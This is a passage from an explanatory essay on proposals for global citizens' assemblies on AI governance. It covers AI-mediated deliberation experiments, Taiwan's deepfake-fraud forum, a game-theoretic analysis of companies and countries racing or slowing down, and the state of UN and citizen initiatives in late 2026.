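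She suggests having several models debate the draft, so that outsiders can examine a record of their disagreements. This would help against one company's bias, but less against a bias that all the models share. A stronger safeguard would be to give the anonymized answers to independent researchers in several countries, who could write their own summaries, both with open models and by hand. Participants could also vote on whether the draft reflected what they had said.

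### Evidence on AI-mediated deliberation

The best-known experiment on AI summaries of political opinion, from 2024, used a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of deliberation. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the system. Bakker later suggested the global AI constitution that Landemore took up.

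In the experiment, people in Britain joined small groups, and each person wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members then rated the statements and wrote criticisms, which the system used to draft a revised version.

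More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and group members tended to be closer to agreement afterwards. The results were similar in an online assembly of about 200 people recruited to resemble the British population.

A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Current models would probably write better statements than the model used in the experiment. But the experiment also differed from Landemore's plan in ways that better writing would not make up for. The groups were small, the participants all lived in one country, and each could read the statement and object to it. With hundreds of millions of participants, very few objections would noticeably affect the text.

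Taiwan has used AI in a deliberation that led to a law. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements with deepfakes of celebrities. From the thousands who volunteered, it chose 447 people by lot so that the group would resemble the population. They met in 44 video rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. About 85% supported a package that included making platforms liable for victims' losses, and a law with similar measures passed with support from several parties. Tang was the minister in charge, so the September proposal comes from someone who has made this kind of process work. This was an easier case than a global assembly on AI, though, because hardly anyone defends fraud and the government that asked the question had the power to act on the answer.

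The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* draws on Taiwan's forums to argue that AI could summarise arguments and map disagreements for international bodies without replacing human judgment. Weinberg (2026), however, concludes in a review for the Carnegie Endowment that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such tools in a way that serves democracy. If he is right, a UN body that ran Landemore's consultation would probably have to rely on the companies' engineers to explain what their models had done.

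The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali raise a more fundamental objection in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), arguing that large language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Some parts of democracy, such as listening to one another, are valuable in themselves, and they are lost when a machine does the listening, even if its summary is perfect. People who disagree deeply also need a procedure that the losers can see was fair. A vote count meets that need because anyone can follow it, but nobody can fully follow how a model turned a million answers into one paragraph. Lazar and Manuali are happier for language models to help people find information, organise and hold their leaders to account.

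Landemore could answer Lazar and Manuali's objection by saying that the chatbot's draft would be only a starting point, and that people would make the formal decisions later. This is a good answer if the later stages take place. But she designed the plan for an emergency in which there may not be time for them, and the chatbot's draft would then be the only constitution. The objection is therefore strongest in the situation the plan is meant for.

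### The game of slowing down together

By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed that AI was moving too fast, but each had reason to fear that a rival would keep going. The American and Chinese governments have the same problem. In their essay that month, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang point out that the race between companies and the race between countries are linked, because American companies and officials use "if we slow down, China wins" as their main argument against binding rules.

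People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think they are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and leaves for a hare only if he no longer trusts the others to stay.

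To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is always worth 3. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. Two companies that each think the other is 70% likely to slow down will both race and get 3, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 4.

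A slowdown is harder to achieve with more rivals if a single defector can ruin it. If a company has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is only 66% (0.9⁴), so the company does better by racing. Each rival would have to be about 93% likely to slow down before slowing down became the company's better choice.

Now suppose that racing against a rival who slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gets the whole market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that is certain its rival will slow down does better by racing, so trust is not enough and somebody has to change the payoffs.

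Donald Trump seems to believe in the second game. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The company heads' support for a slower pace does not show that they are in a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rival to slow down. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is somewhat better evidence, since the company gave something up by waiting, but it was a small step.

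The danger of AI itself can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 5 points, a catastrophe would be 100 points worse, and slowing down together is worth 4 and removes the danger. A leader who thinks racing ahead carries a 2% chance of catastrophe would value it at 5 − 100 × 0.02 = 3, and would rather slow down with the rival. The same leader would still prefer to race if the chance were below 1%.

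So Landemore and Tang are probably right about people who share Amodei's fears, but wrong about people who think the danger is negligible. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which view it holds. If both governments came to trust the same evidence that the danger was serious, that shared trust could help bring about a slowdown as much as promises between them.

### What an assembly adds to inspection

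Landemore and Tang argue that players in a stag hunt need verification and a witness they all find credible to trust each other. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so their reports cannot reassure a rival company, much less a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

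A citizens' assembly could not check for itself whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. It would have to rely on inspectors, whom rival countries could consult directly. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, which allowed them to trust the result without a citizens' assembly.

Good inspection also reduces the harm from misplaced trust, because a company that learns within days that its rival is cheating can start racing again before it has lost much. Suppose this raised the value of slowing down alone in the first game from 0 to 2. Slowing down would then be worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), making it the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to slow down, instead of 75%.

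An assembly might be more useful in choosing what the inspectors check. Missiles are easy to count, but agreeing on how capable an AI may become before everyone has to wait is much harder. Where to set that limit depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Beijing would suspect that any limit Washington proposed was meant to protect an American lead, and Washington would be suspicious of Beijing's proposals too. A limit proposed by several hundred people drawn by lot from every region would be harder to dismiss as a trick, provided the rivals trusted the lottery and the briefings.

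The assembly could also question the inspectors in public. If they reported that a company had broken the limit, the company's government would find it harder to hide this. But this requires an inspection system whose owners will let assembly members see the results, and the most useful details may be secret. Governments would do better to start by building an inspection system that both sides trust.

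### Whether a global assembly would be too slow

The practical objection Landemore takes most seriously is that AI could change a great deal while organisers are still setting up the assembly, for example by recruiting translators. This is why her August plan begins with chatbots. But much more of the delay comes from creating an assembly than from the discussion.

The nearest example is the Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). Its assembly on food and climate did not start until January 2026, but the 105 members then needed only 14 three-hour online sessions over eight weeks (Mehr Demokratie, *Climate and food from a global perspective*). A standing assembly with members, interpreters and briefings already in place could hold its whole discussion during one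 of the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law. Members could also set the standard of evidence in advance and leave specialists to apply it, so the assembly would not have to judge every new model.

If an assembly has to authorise a slowdown, but there is no time to hold an assembly without a slowdown, the assembly will never meet. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to a short slowdown first and then asking an assembly whether to extend it.

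Holding an assembly quickly also carries a risk, because people can keep relying on its verdict after the knowledge behind it is out of date. If a global assembly on the environment had met in 1970, its members might well have called for cleaner air and left climate change for later. Politicians could then have cited them for decades. Similarly, an assembly on AI that met before its members had good evidence about extreme risks could make those risks look like a minority concern. Its decisions should come with a date by which another assembly must review them.

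### Power over Washington and Beijing

If a global assembly of 105 people reflected the world's population, it would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States. Each member would represent about 78 million people. An American president who disliked the assembly's verdict could ask why 101 foreigners should decide what American companies build, and many voters would think the question was fair. The Chinese government could ignore the assembly, or put pressure on the Chinese members, who would have to return to China afterwards.

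Landemore answers that a shared text gives a coalition something to organise around. Such a text would at least have an audience in the United States, where Hendrix reports that between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls in 2026 said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If an assembly heard the arguments against a slowdown, including the one about China, and still recommended one, it would give these people a better case than a poll does and something specific to ask of a candidate. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to put pressure on their government.

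Other countries could add penalties for breaking an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing while a rival slows down is worth only one point more than slowing down together, so a two-point penalty would remove the temptation. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. In principle, they could refuse to supply a country that broke the agreement.

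Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is very unlikely to cut off American companies at an assembly's request. China already cannot buy the best Dutch chipmaking machines, so it has less to lose from being cut off. The loss of diplomatic credibility that Landemore mentions might matter to the American and Chinese governments, but probably less than the lead in a technology they regard as decisive. Without their consent, a global assembly could only influence the debate over how fast AI is developed.

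### What exists in December 2026

No global citizens' assembly on AI has official authority. A 2024 options paper, described by The Living Library, set out five designs, ranging from an independent global assembly to adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects. Patel and Wilson, who were helping to build the Global Citizens' Assembly, wrote in March 2025 that it would start deliberating on AI in early 2026. The assembly discussed food and climate then instead.

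The Global Citizens' Assembly had the backing of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Its members asked how to grow, share and use food so that everyone has enough while the world deals with climate change. The assembly's *Global assemblies* lists 22 "Calls to Action" as the result. *Where everyone on Earth can take part* still names AI governance as one of the subjects the organisers are developing the assembly for. Their having some experience of working across time zones would help, but an assembly on food does not show whether members could agree on a limit for AI that two governments would obey.

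A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to connect many local discussions to international negotiations. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its main request to governments is for "docking points", official places in a negotiation where somebody has to hear and consider assemblies' conclusions.

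In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies justifies the proposal by claiming that public participation cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock. This is too optimistic, since the Belgian panel had a government sponsor and still apparently changed no decisions. But docking points would at least make it harder for officials to ignore an assembly.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the obvious body for an assembly to connect to. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The week before, a new scientific panel of 40 independent experts had published its preliminary report, which warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's growing abilities. Such a panel could brief an assembly, and rivals might trust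 it more than experts chosen by a company.

The organisers had also received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The people who send submissions to the UN are not a random sample, but the difference is a reason not to assume that governments share their citizens' priorities.

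The dialogue produced no binding commitments. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence", including the protection of human rights and the view that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed the large share of submissions from Asia and Africa but noted that the UN has no legal power to turn such talks into enforceable promises. There was little discussion of AI in war and domestic surveillance, and the United States took little or no part in the dialogue.

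The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and Geneva will host an international AI summit the same year. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on linking public deliberation to both meetings. An assembly would have most influence if the governments attending promised beforehand to reply publicly to each of its recommendations. They could promise this without agreeing to slow anything down.
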